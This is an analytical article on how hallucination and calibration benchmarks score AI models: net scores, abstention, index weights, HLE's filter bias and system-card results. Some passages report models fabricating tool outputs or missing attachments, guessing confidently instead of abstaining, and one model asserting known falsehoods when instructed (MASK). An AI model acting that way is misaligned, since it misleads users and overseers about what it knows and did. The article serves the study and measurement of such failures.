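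Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without any mention of scoring, the safeguard made all four models less accurate than their ordinary answers, with GPT-5 falling from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a one-point deduction per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question.

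When the researchers announced the rules, the safeguard helped at every threshold they tried, including zero. Abstaining makes no sense at zero, so there they replaced the safeguard with a different procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The results at high thresholds are more worrying. With deductions of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard even though they had been given the rules, so they were answering many questions they should have abstained on.

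People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question outside a test. A model may follow a stated rule perfectly and still misjudge how much a wrong dose matters to a nurse who doesn't mention the stakes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and also see a place for tests with unstated rules, if the scoring fits the context. Whether benchmark makers should add thresholds to existing tests is also disputed.

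### From 4.8 to 54

When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5 gave so many wrong answers that its net score was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus was less accurate, at 36%, but led because it abstained more.

No model led in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net scores in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences. Among models whose developers publish their size, larger ones generally had higher accuracy but not consistently lower hallucination rates. Whether a model abstains when it doesn't know the answer seems to depend more on how developers train it than on how much knowledge it can store.

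Scores rose sharply within a year. Around November 1, 2026, the leaders on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were Gemini 4 Carbon with a net score of 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the rest.

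The change from 4.8 to 54 is not an exact measure of progress because version 1.1 has a different question set. It probably understates the improvement, since Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions, which lowered most models' scores.

Training on published questions does not seem to explain the rise either. Artificial Analysis released 600 of the original questions and kept the rest private. When it launched version 1.1 in October 2026, net scores across 86 models averaged only 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

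### The model that never answers

A model that abstained from every question would have had a net score of zero, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. No real model came close, since the model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions and the next attempted 65%.

They suggest deducting half a point per error instead. The formula above then gives a threshold of one third, so a model would gain by giving answers with a 60% chance of being wrong. Model A would rise from 0 to 22.5, and a model that never answers would still get zero. This would move more models above zero but also encourage more guessing.

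If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, a model that is wrong more often than right is worse than one that never answers. The low rank of most models at launch is therefore not really a fault in the score. The problem is that a useless model and one like A, which answers 45 of 100 questions correctly, can both score zero. Accuracy separates the two, so it is useful alongside the net score.

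Scoring partial answers the same as abstentions leaves a smaller loophole. A model that can't determine whether the heating value is 24.8 or 25.2 risks a point by choosing one, but it could give the partial answer "25" without risking a point.

### A hallucination rate with a moving denominator

The hallucination rate leaves out every question a model gets right, so it can rise when the model improves. Suppose model B learns the answers to 30 of the 45 questions it had skipped. It now has 70 right, 15 wrong and 15 abstentions. It makes no new errors, and its net score rises from 25 to 55. But its hallucination rate doubles from 25% to 50%, because the same 15 errors are now divided by 30 questions instead of 60.

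The table gives real examples from published scores. It shows each model's approximate percentages of right and wrong answers, some of them calculated from the model's other scores. The last column leaves out partial answers and abstentions.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Launch | 16 | 22 | 26% | 58% |
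| GPT-5 (high) | Launch | 39 | 49 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 11% | 7% |

At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, and GPT-5's was more than three times as high. Yet both models were wrong slightly more than half the time when they gave a definite answer. Haiku's rate was low because it often declined to answer. Declining is useful if a program can send those questions to a search engine, but it doesn't make the remaining answers trustworthy. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, but it also guessed on most of the questions it didn't know, and its hallucination rate of about 69% correctly reflects this.

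The rate therefore measures only how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one. As with counts of confident errors, a reader deciding whether to trust an answer needs a different denominator, the one used in the last column.

### Wrong keys under a penalty

Deductions also magnify the effect of errors in the answer key. Under ordinary marking, a model that answers correctly loses one point when the key is wrong. Under the net score it loses two, because it misses the point it earned and also receives a deduction for an error it did not make. The loss is four points at a threshold of 0.75 and ten at 0.9.

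If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, as Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA, a model that answers every question correctly gets 97% under ordinary marking. Its net score is 94, and its score at a threshold of 0.9 is 70. If more than 10% of the keys are wrong, it scores below zero at that threshold, which is worse than a model that never answers.

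## Combining expert-level and short-fact results

Models A and B from the previous section got 45% and 40% of their short-fact questions right, but A gave three times as many wrong answers. Suppose they also score 60% and 55% on HLE-Diamond. A is more accurate on both tests, but B is still much less likely to make something up, so a buyer has to decide which matters more.

A *profile* reports each test score separately and lets readers decide how much each test should count. An *index* multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the people who choose the weights make that decision for everyone who relies on the total.

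### Profiles in system cards

AI companies usually publish profiles in *system cards*, documents that describe how they tested a new model. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic tested recall with three sets of questions:

| Set | Who wrote the questions | Who can inspect them | What the set adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100Q-Hard | People, for Anthropic's internal use | Anthropic | Hard questions whose answers the company has not published |
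| SimpleQA Verified | People, for OpenAI; a Google team later cleaned the set | Anyone | Comparison with other companies' models |
| AA-Omniscience | An automated system built on GPT-5 | Anyone, for the public part | Professional subjects, and a prompt that invites abstention |

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview got 60.1% right on 100Q-Hard, 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. The previous best on the first two was Claude Opus 4.6, with about 41% and 46%, so Mythos Preview gained about 19 and 24 points. A model could have picked up SimpleQA's answers from the web, but that is a much less likely explanation for the gain on 100Q-Hard, which is an internal set.

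Outsiders cannot check the quality of 100Q-Hard, however, and its name suggests that it has only 100 questions. At that size, a score near 60% has a standard error of about five points, which is small enough to confirm a gain of 19 points but not to separate two models that are four points apart.

Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of the 100Q-Hard questions correctly, said it was unsure on 12.9%, and got about 27% wrong. It therefore declined only about a third of the questions it did not get right. Its share of correct answers would have been the same if it had declined all of them, so a profile that gives only that share does not distinguish confident errors from questions the model declined.

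The card also reports tests of *input hallucination*, in which a model invents something the user never supplied. Some prompts referred to a missing attachment, and others asked for a tool that the model did not have. Earlier models often made up results as if they had run a command or queried a database. On the missing-tool prompts, Mythos Preview avoided this 84.8% of the time, compared with 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had set the earlier record on both recall tests, so those tests alone would not have shown that it did worse here than the model it replaced.

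### When the breakdown matters more than the score

By September 2026 Anthropic had changed the profile. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, uses only AA-Omniscience in the section on factual hallucinations. The section gives a net score and a separate chart of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

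Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, or 57 on the scale from −100 to 100. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. Unlike the net scores, the chart shows that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The two increases must have been roughly equal, since the net score barely changed. A user who can check answers might welcome the change, but one who can't would probably prefer Mythos 5.

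Anthropic ran the public part of AA-Omniscience, whose questions and answers any developer can download. Dropping the other two sets leaves the card without a result on an internal set such as 100Q-Hard, and so without a second measurement of whether the model has become more likely to guess.

The figure of 57 also differs from the net score of 46 that Artificial Analysis later published for Fable 5.1. The 46 comes from version 1.1 of the test, which appeared a month after the card, so Anthropic must have used the original questions. A profile therefore has to include the test's version and split as well as its name.

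Other honesty results in the card are mixed. Mythos 5.1 invented inputs much less often than earlier models in Anthropic's automated audit. But it did worse than other recent Claude models on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated belief under pressure from a user or from the developer's instructions. Anthropic found that the model was more willing to assert things it knew to be false, such as that the moon landing was faked, if the instructions asked for it and the claim seemed fairly harmless. Unlike a wrong answer on AA-Omniscience, which may be an honest mistake, a wrong answer on MASK contradicts what the model has said it believes. Averaging these results into one honesty score would hide where the model improved and where it got worse.

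HLE appears more than 50 pages later in the card, under agentic search in the capabilities chapter. Anthropic blocked a list of websites for that test, whereas its AA-Omniscience run allowed no web access. The layout presents expert-level questions as a measure of capability and short facts as a measure of honesty, although a model can also bluff on a question about Palmyrene or random walks, where a reader is less likely to notice.

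### Why the companies' profiles are hard to compare

OpenAI tests for hallucination differently. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* reviews the system card for that model, which OpenAI released soon after Mythos Preview. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on real conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, and on a sample meant to resemble ordinary traffic. On the ordinary-traffic sample, it gave overconfident answers more often than the previous model. It was much less likely to fabricate tool results or present a partial answer as complete.

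Real conversations cover what people actually ask, which neither HLE nor AA-Omniscience is designed to do. But they have no answer key, so a grader has to decide what counts as overconfident. OpenAI suspected that false alarms explained part of the increase and said it would investigate. Mowshowitz replies that until a company has investigated, it should assume the worst. Flagged conversations also over-represent the mistakes of whichever models users were talking to, so a new model can improve on them while making new mistakes elsewhere. HLE's model filter creates the same problem.

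Google's November 2025 table of results for Gemini 3 Pro listed HLE and SimpleQA Verified together but gave only accuracy for each, so readers could not tell how often a model declined to answer rather than answering wrongly.

The three companies are hard to compare because they report different tests, or report the same test in different ways. Mowshowitz suggests that every company should run all the tests that any of them runs. This would be expensive, and companies would have to share internal sets such as 100Q-Hard, making them less private. It would be cheaper for the companies to agree on one public short-fact test and one expert-level test, and to publish the counts of right, wrong and declined answers for both.

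A model's rank on a single test can depend on which measure is used. According to *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy and net score but 15th for hallucination rate, all based on the same replies. An advertisement could truthfully quote only the first two ranks.

### The weights of the Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines the two kinds of test in one number. Version 4.0 already included both AA-Omniscience and HLE. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four categories, and each category is worth 25% of the total. The categories for knowledge work, coding and science consist mostly of longer tasks, such as changing a software project or analysing a folder of business documents. The fourth category, General, consists of AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond.

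Artificial Analysis splits AA-Omniscience into two parts. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. HLE-Diamond accuracy has the remaining 10%. For models A and B, the calculation is:

| Part | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 10% | 0.10 × 45 = 4.5 | 0.10 × 40 = 4.0 |
| One minus hallucination rate | 5% | 0.05 × 18 = 0.9 | 0.05 × 75 = 3.75 |
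| HLE-Diamond accuracy | 10% | 0.10 × 60 = 6.0 | 0.10 × 55 = 5.5 |
| Total, out of 25 | 25% | 11.4 | 13.3 |

B leads the index by 1.8 points although it is less accurate on both tests. One point of accuracy on either test adds 0.10 to the index, and one point of hallucination rate subtracts 0.05, so each point of accuracy offsets two points of hallucination rate. A's five-point lead on each test therefore offsets 20 points of hallucination rate, but A's rate is 57 points higher than B's.

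The ranking depends on that 5%. If all 15% of AA-Omniscience's weight went to accuracy, A would lead by 1.25 points. From there, moving about 2% of the index's weight from accuracy to the hallucination rate would produce a tie. Chance matters much less. Artificial Analysis runs each test once, with 3,000 questions on AA-Omniscience and 1,000 on HLE-Diamond, and the difference between the two totals has a standard error of only about 0.3 points.

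Half of HLE-Diamond's questions test knowledge, so the General category devotes about 15% of the whole index to knowledge, 5% to reasoning on hard closed-ended problems, and 5% to not making things up. The other 75% of the index also tests reasoning, in longer tasks.

### How the index treats a guess

The weights imply a rule about when a model should guess, though it is not obvious from the percentages. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience and *h* its hallucination rate, both as fractions. The two parts together contribute

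10*a* + 5(1 − *h*).

Suppose the model replaces a few abstentions with answers that each have a probability *q* of being right. For every 1% of questions it changes, accuracy rises by *q* points. The hallucination rate rises by (1 − *q* + *hq*)/(1 − *a*) points, because there are more wrong answers and fewer questions left in the denominator. The guesses pay only if

10*q* > 5(1 − *q* + *hq*)/(1 − *a*),

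which simplifies to

*q* > 1 / (2(1 − *a*) + 1 − *h*).

For B, with *a* = 0.40 and *h* = 0.25, the threshold is 51%, almost the same as under the net score. For A, with *a* = 0.45 and *h* = 0.82, it is 78%. So the index discourages guessing more strongly in the model that already guesses more. This effect is a by-product of the formula and can go wrong, though it may look sensible.

Claude Fable 5.1 got about 68% of the questions right and 22% wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the other 10%. These results contribute about 8.4 points to the index. If the model learned the answer to every question in that last 10% and made no new mistakes, its accuracy would rise to 78%, which is worth 7.8 points. But every reply that wasn't right would then be wrong, so the hallucination rate would be 100% and the second part would fall to zero. The model's contribution would drop from about 8.4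 points to 7.8 even though it had become strictly more useful.

Real models are unlikely to improve in exactly this way. New knowledge would normally turn some wrong answers into right ones too, and if the hallucination rate stayed the same, each extra point of accuracy would add its full 0.10. Still, the example shows a problem with including a rate whose denominator shrinks in a weighted sum. Basing the deduction on wrong answers as a share of all questions would avoid this problem.

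A model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero, so it receives the full 5 points for that part. Model A, with 45% of its answers right, receives 5.4 points from the two AA-Omniscience parts combined. A model that never answers would still not rank well overall, because it would earn nothing on HLE-Diamond and little or nothing on the other parts of the index.

### HLE-Diamond without its confidence scores

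Artificial Analysis runs HLE, the expert-level test, with its official prompt and grader instructions, so it collects a stated confidence with every answer. However, the index uses only whether each answer is right or wrong.

Counting the confidence scores could change a ranking. Suppose A states 90% confidence for all 1,000 of its answers on HLE-Diamond, of which 600 are right. B uses three levels:

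| Model B's stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 320 | 80 |
| 60% | 150 | 150 |
| 30% | 80 | 220 |
| All answers | 550 | 450 |

If answers below 50% confidence count as abstentions and each remaining error loses one point, A has 600 right and 400 wrong, for a net score of 20 per 100 questions. B has 470 right and 230 wrong, for a net score of 24. This rescoring puts B ahead without any new questions or model runs. For a fair comparison, the prompt would have to state the rule in advance, because a model may report its confidence differently when the number affects its score.

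Image questions are an even clearer example. HLE-Diamond has 272 of them, and Artificial Analysis gives a model that can't process images only the text, then grades it on all 1,000 questions. For many of these questions, the honest reply is that there is no image. That reply scores zero, the same as a wrong answer based on an invented description. Inventing a description will occasionally lead to a right answer. Anthropic's test of missing attachments rewards the honest reply. In the index, a text-only model can lose up to 2.7 points on these questions, and it can recover any of them only by answering without seeing the image.

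### Rescoring old tests or adding new ones

Kalai and colleagues argue that an extra hallucination test can't do much while most prominent tests still reward guessing. They want the makers of the main benchmarks to change their scoring so that a wrong answer gets fewer points than an abstention.

A short calculation shows the strength of their argument. Suppose a developer trains a model to do well on a group of tests, and a share *p* of the total weight is on tests that deduct one point per error. On the other tests, an error costs nothing. A guess that has a probability *q* of being right then has an expected value of

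*q* − *p* × (1 − *q*),

so guessing pays whenever *q* is above *p*/(1 + *p*).

| Share of weight on penalised tests | A guess pays if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

If one of ten equally weighted tests penalises wrong answers, it discourages only guesses that are very unlikely to be right. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini would have correctly answered about 9% of the questions it skipped. With one such test in ten, its developer would have gained almost nothing by teaching it to skip those questions.

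The same dilution happens inside the Intelligence Index. On AA-Omniscience alone, B should guess if it has at least a 51% chance of being right. If B would otherwise skip an equal share of HLE-Diamond questions, and it follows the same guessing rule on both tests, the combined threshold falls to about 32%.

This reasoning assumes that a model's tendency to guess is the same on every test. Those who prefer a separate test can reply that models adjust to instructions, as GPT-5-mini did when told to guess. If developers can train a model to guess in exams and abstain elsewhere, accuracy tests may do little harm. The dispute then depends on what the model does when a user gives no instructions about guessing, which is the normal situation outside a test. GPT-5-mini mostly abstained in that case, but o4-mini did not.

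A separate test also has practical advantages. Its maker can invite abstention from the start, choose questions that suit a penalty, and leave older tests unchanged so that their scores remain comparable over time. The owners of existing benchmarks don't have to agree on the size of the deduction. Artificial Analysis (2025) published a tenth of AA-Omniscience's questions at launch to help developers build more reliable models, and the best net scores rose steeply over the following year. This is some evidence against the claim that an added test will be outweighed, although companies also had customer complaints to respond to. But nine months after AA-Omniscience came out, Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor.

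Phan and colleagues chose the mildest remedy for HLE by keeping accuracy as the score and reporting calibration error alongside it. A model can then give its best answer to a hard question and still signal that it is probably wrong. On expert-level questions, this is often more useful than declining to answer, since a specialist may want an uncertain idea to check. It also avoids choosing one penalty for wrong answers to suit users with different stakes, such as a film fan and an engineer working on a furnace.

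Its weakness is that a number in a second column has little influence on a ranking. For example, confidence scores are part of the official HLE-Diamond procedure, but the Intelligence Index, which combines the test with others, does not include them.

Rescoring has its own difficulties on expert-level questions, because a penalty doubles the points lost to a wrong answer key and HLE's keys have been unreliable. It would also do less than it appears to if the penalty stops at zero, because abstaining is worthwhile only when a wrong answer scores less than a blank. Artificial Analysis already uses a penalty that stops at zero on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that is not part of the index. Any material hallucination there reduces the score for the whole task to zero. This encourages a model with a good draft to remove a doubtful citation, but it doesn't discourage a model from inventing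 one when it would otherwise submit nothing.

Kalai and colleagues have the better argument about incentives, at least wherever a single total decides which model gets attention. The organisation that publishes such a total is best placed to act on this argument. Artificial Analysis runs every test in its index itself, so it could announce a confidence threshold for HLE-Diamond and replace accuracy with the resulting net score without waiting for other benchmark makers. Until the answer keys contain fewer errors, a small deduction for wrong answers would be safer than a large one. System cards have no total, so separate counts and a calibration error are enough if the company publishes them for both expert-level and short-fact tests.

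### A reporting template

All three proposals need the number of right, wrong and declined answers and, where the prompt asks for it, the confidence stated with each answer. If publishers report these, readers can apply their own penalty. The table shows a template filled in for model B with the invented results above. The heading of a real report should also give the model's exact version, its reasoning and safeguard settings, the grader, the test split and the date.

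| Item | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | HLE-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and runs | 3,000, one run | 1,000, one run |
| Web search or other tools | None | None |
| Abstention | Invited, penalty not stated | Not invited |
| Right / wrong / declined | 40% / 15% / 45% | 55% / 45% / 0% |
| Partial answers | 0% | No such grade |
| Net score, with 95% margin | 25 ± 2.5 | 10 ± 6 |
| Wrong share of definite answers | 27% | 45% |
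| Mean stated confidence | Not requested | 63% |
| RMS calibration error | Not requested | 9% |
| AUROC | Not requested | 0.74 |
| Wrong answers among those at 90% confidence or more | Not requested | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Estimated share of wrong keys | None published | None published |
| Weight in any index | Accuracy 10%, one minus hallucination rate 5% | Accuracy 10% |

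## What the results show about overconfidence

Most published HLE results cover only two rows of that template, accuracy and calibration error. Both were poor at the launch in January 2025. GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right, with a calibration error of 89%, and o1 got 8.0% right, with an error of 83%. DeepSeek-R1 could not read images, so it took only the text questions, which make up 86% of the exam according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*. It got 8.5% of those right, with an error of 73%.

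Accuracy then rose quickly, though not as quickly as HLE's makers had thought possible. Live Science quotes them as saying models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. In November 2025, The Independent's *New Google AI posts top marks in 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reported scores of 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 31.6% for GPT-5 Pro, and 41% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, which Google had not yet released. By late November 2026, the top score on Phan and colleagues' leaderboard had reached 54.8%.

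| Date | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| April 2025 | o3 (high) | 20.3% | 34% | 54% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 57% | 95% |
| November 2026 | Second place | 46.5% | 20% | 67% |
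| November 2026 | First place | 54.8% | 39% | 94% |

The last column is useful because a model's calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy, so accuracy plus calibration error is an upper limit on mean confidence. In practice, mean confidence can exceed this limit by a few points because HLE's code seems to leave out the most confident answers. For instance, Han and colleagues report a mean confidence of 93% for o1, two points above the limit, which would be impossible if the code counted every answer.

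Scores are higher on HLE-Diamond, the revised set of 1,000 questions. In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 68%, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 37%. Claude Fable 5.2 later reached about 80%. Artificial Analysis scores only whether the answer is right, so these results don't measure calibration. Higher accuracy also limits average overconfidence. A model that is right 80% of the time can be overconfident by at most 20 points on average, even if it states 100% confidence every time.

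### Calibration at equal accuracy

Calibration error fell from 89% for GPT-4o to 39% for the leading entry of November 2026. This drop may come from higher accuracy alone, with confidence unchanged and no improvement in how well the model judges its own answers. A model that reported 94% confidence on every question would have a calibration error of 91% at GPT-4o's accuracy and 39% at the leading entry's.

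The second-place model does state lower confidence than GPT-4o on these questions. Its mean confidence was at most about 70%, even allowing for the answers that the code leaves out. GPT-4o's must have been at least about 80%, because no single gap can exceed 100 points, so an RMS error of 89% requires an average gap of at least 79 points.

Comparing models with nearly the same accuracy removes most of the mechanical effect. These pairs come from the November 2026 leaderboard:

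| Accuracy of the two models | Lower calibration error | Higher calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 46.5% and 46.4% | 20% | 51% |
| 44.3% and 44.5% | 38% | 51% |
| 20.3% (o3) and 21.6% | 34% | 72% |
| 18.1% (o4-mini) and 18.2% | 57% | 71% |
| 7.9% and 8.0% (o1) | 70% | 83% |

Wrong answer keys can't explain differences this large, since they affect equally accurate models by about the same amount. Calibration varies for reasons other than accuracy, such as how each developer trains its models to express doubt.

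In August 2025, the leaderboard of Phan and colleagues had eight entries with accuracies between 13% and 26%, and their calibration errors averaged 57%. Seven more entries in that range appeared over the next 15 months, with an average calibration error of 58% and almost the same mean accuracy. Newer models in that range tend to be small or cheap, so this doesn't show that the best models haven't improved. But it does suggest that most of the fall in calibration error since launch came from higher accuracy, with lower confidence also contributing in a few models.

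A model can score higher than another and still be less well calibrated. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro well ahead of GPT-5, which scored 25.3%, but Gemini's calibration error was seven points higher.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 (at its "xhigh" setting) is fourth on the November 2026 list with 46.1% accuracy, statistically tied with the models in second and third place. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer any of the three, but the other two have calibration errors of 20% and 51%. The leaderboard lists no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

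### What o3 and o4-mini did differently

Han and colleagues compared HLE with GSM8K, the set of simple mathematics problems, to find out whether o3's lower calibration error meant that it knew more about its own mistakes:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K confidence | HLE accuracy | HLE confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 97% | 84% | 20% | 55% |
| o4-mini (high) | 97% | 99% | 18% | 77% |
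| o3-mini (high) | 96% | 100% | 13% | 96% |
| o1 | 96% | 100% | 8% | 93% |

All four models stated lower confidence on the harder test, so their confidence carried some information, but the drop was far too small. o1's accuracy fell by 88 points and its confidence by 7. o3's accuracy fell by 76 points and its confidence by 29, which is better but still less than half the drop that calibration would require.

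Han and colleagues found that o3's stated confidence on HLE was spread almost evenly across the whole scale, while o1's was nearly always high. Their plot of accuracy against confidence showed no strong relationship.

Random confidence scores would have given o4-mini a calibration error of 39% instead of 57%, and o3-mini 42% instead of 80%. Only o3 did about as well as random scores. Most likely, o3 had become less sure in general and had learned little about which HLE answers were wrong. For users, that is still an improvement on o1, because a confidence score of 55% at least prompts them to check the answer.

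### An exam made of the model's own mistakes

HLE's model filter makes it harder to infer overconfidence from any of these numbers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 candidate questions, states 60% confidence each time, and gets 600 right. The organisers discard those 600 questions and publish the other 400. On the published exam, the model has an accuracy of 0% and a calibration error of 60%, even though its answers and stated confidence are the same as before.

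This distortion may persist or disappear when the model takes the finished exam, depending on what the 60% meant. If the model knew 600 answers and lacked the other 400, it will fail the same 400 again. If it had a 60% chance of solving each question on any given run, it will now solve about 240 of the 400 and look perfectly calibrated. GPT-4o and o1 had failed nearly all of the exam's questions before and scored only 3% and 8% when they took it, so most of their failures were repeatable.

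The filter therefore explains why the launch models had such low accuracy, but can it explain the whole gap between their accuracy and their confidence? A calibrated model that varies its confidence makes most of its mistakes on answers it was unsure of:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| All answers | 1,000 | 640 | 360 |

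Its mean confidence is 64% on all 1,000 questions but only 42% on the 360 it got wrong. In general, if *p* is the stated confidence, the mean confidence on the mistakes of a calibrated model is

mean of *p* × (1 − *p*) / mean of (1 − *p*).

This cannot exceed the mean of *p*, which for a calibrated model equals its accuracy on the full set. It reaches that mean in the example with 60% on every question.

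This gives a rough test for o1, one of the models in the filter. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed, so o1 answered at most about 81% of the attempts correctly. If it had been perfectly calibrated, its mean confidence on the questions that passed would have been no more than 81%, but its mean confidence on HLE was 93%. The looser rule for multiple-choice questions could raise the limit by a few points, but not to 93%.

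So o1 was probably overconfident, unless the reviewers favoured the questions on which it was most sure. But the calculation establishes that its confidence exceeded its accuracy by only about 12 points, while the gap on HLE was 85. The true gap for the kind of questions contributors submitted could be anywhere between these, and HLE's published results can't narrow the range.

### Why later models suffer less from the filter

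The filter did not select questions based on the mistakes of models released after it ran, so the distortion for a newer model depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the older models. Suppose a newer model also gets 600 of the 1,000 candidate questions right and states 60% confidence each time, and the exam again consists of the 400 questions that the older model failed.

| Mistakes the two models share | Newer model's accuracy on the 400 | Apparent overconfidence |
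|---|---|---|
| 160, as chance would give | 60% | 0 points |
| 280 | 30% | 30 points |
| 400 | 0% | 60 points |

Some extra overlap is almost certain. A question that requires a long proof or an obscure fact is hard for most models, and different companies train on much of the same text. An incorrect answer key also makes a question appear hard for every model.

But a newer model can avoid the gap if its stated confidence reflects which questions are hard. In the middle row, it gets 120 of the 400 kept questions right and 480 of the 600 discarded ones, so it would be calibrated on both groups if it stated 30% confidence on the first and 80% on the second. The model used in the filter can't avoid the gap this way, because it got every kept question wrong. To look calibrated, it would have to state 0% confidence on all of them, but a model that could detect that its answers were certainly wrong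 would give different ones.

For recent models, a high calibration error on HLE mostly reflects a failure to recognise unusually hard questions. This weakness matters to a specialist who asks only such questions, but the calibration error is poor evidence of how overconfident the model is in ordinary use.

The September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling replaces some questions that had become too easy because recent models could answer them. This removes some of those models' correct answers, so their accuracy will fall relative to their confidence. A higher calibration error on the new version would therefore not show that the models had become more overconfident.

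A fair comparison of two models needs questions that neither helped to select, with the same prompt, grader and checked answer key. HLE's organisers could have got closer to this by asking models to state their confidence during the filter stage and publishing results for a random sample of all attempts, including those that models answered correctly. Those results could have shown whether GPT-4o and o1 were also highly confident on questions they got right. Comparing o1 with a 2026 model on the finished exam does not meet this standard, because the filter used o1's mistakes and could not have used the newer model's. Comparing two 2026 models would be fairer.

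### The same models on unfiltered questions

ConfidenceBench comes closer to a fair test. Matthew ffrench-Constant wrote its 200 multiple-choice questions by hand, without help from a language model, and kept them private. They fall into four groups of 50:

- **Spatial reasoning**, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table.
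- **Precise arithmetic**, such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and rounding the result.
- **Word lookup**, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter book.
- **Unknowable facts**, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on April 1, 2026.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran each of the 15 models three times. A human volunteer also answered the questions, with internet access and one minute for each. The table shows the volunteer and five of the models.

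| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 9% | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 77% | 7% | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 7% | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 5% | 0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 20% | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 34% | 0.367 |

With only 200 questions in ten bands, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of around 5% by chance. The best models were therefore close to perfectly calibrated, as far as so small a test can measure. But *HLE-Verified* reports calibration errors on HLE of 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for GPT-5. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four groups.

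HLE and ConfidenceBench differ in more than the filter. HLE reports RMS error, which is never lower than ECE, and three-quarters of its questions are not multiple choice. The ConfidenceBench prompt also explains that 50 means a coin flip and 25 means a random guess among four options, so a model that is guessing has a sensible number to state. HLE's prompt doesn't explain the scale this way, which may account for some of the difference in results.

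The results for unknowable questions show how much the scale matters. Good models stated 25% confidence, as expected for a guess, but they answered correctly far more often than one time in four. Perhaps some of the options were less plausible than intended (a kiosk in Madrid is more likely to be some colours than others). The models were therefore scored as underconfident, even though 25% was a reasonable confidence to state.

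Severe overconfidence can occur without a filter, as it did with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The model gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, but its accuracy differed little between the two groups. Most of the overconfidence came from spatial and word-lookup questions. Flash-Lite was also one of Google's newest models in the study, yet it was worse calibrated than both Gemini 2.5 models, so newer models aren't always better calibrated.

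Model size and reasoning effort were better predictors of Brier score. In all three companies' model families, the larger model of a generation had the better score. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. The difference between standard and high is smaller than the variation between runs, so extra reasoning may not help beyond a certain point.

### The hard-easy effect

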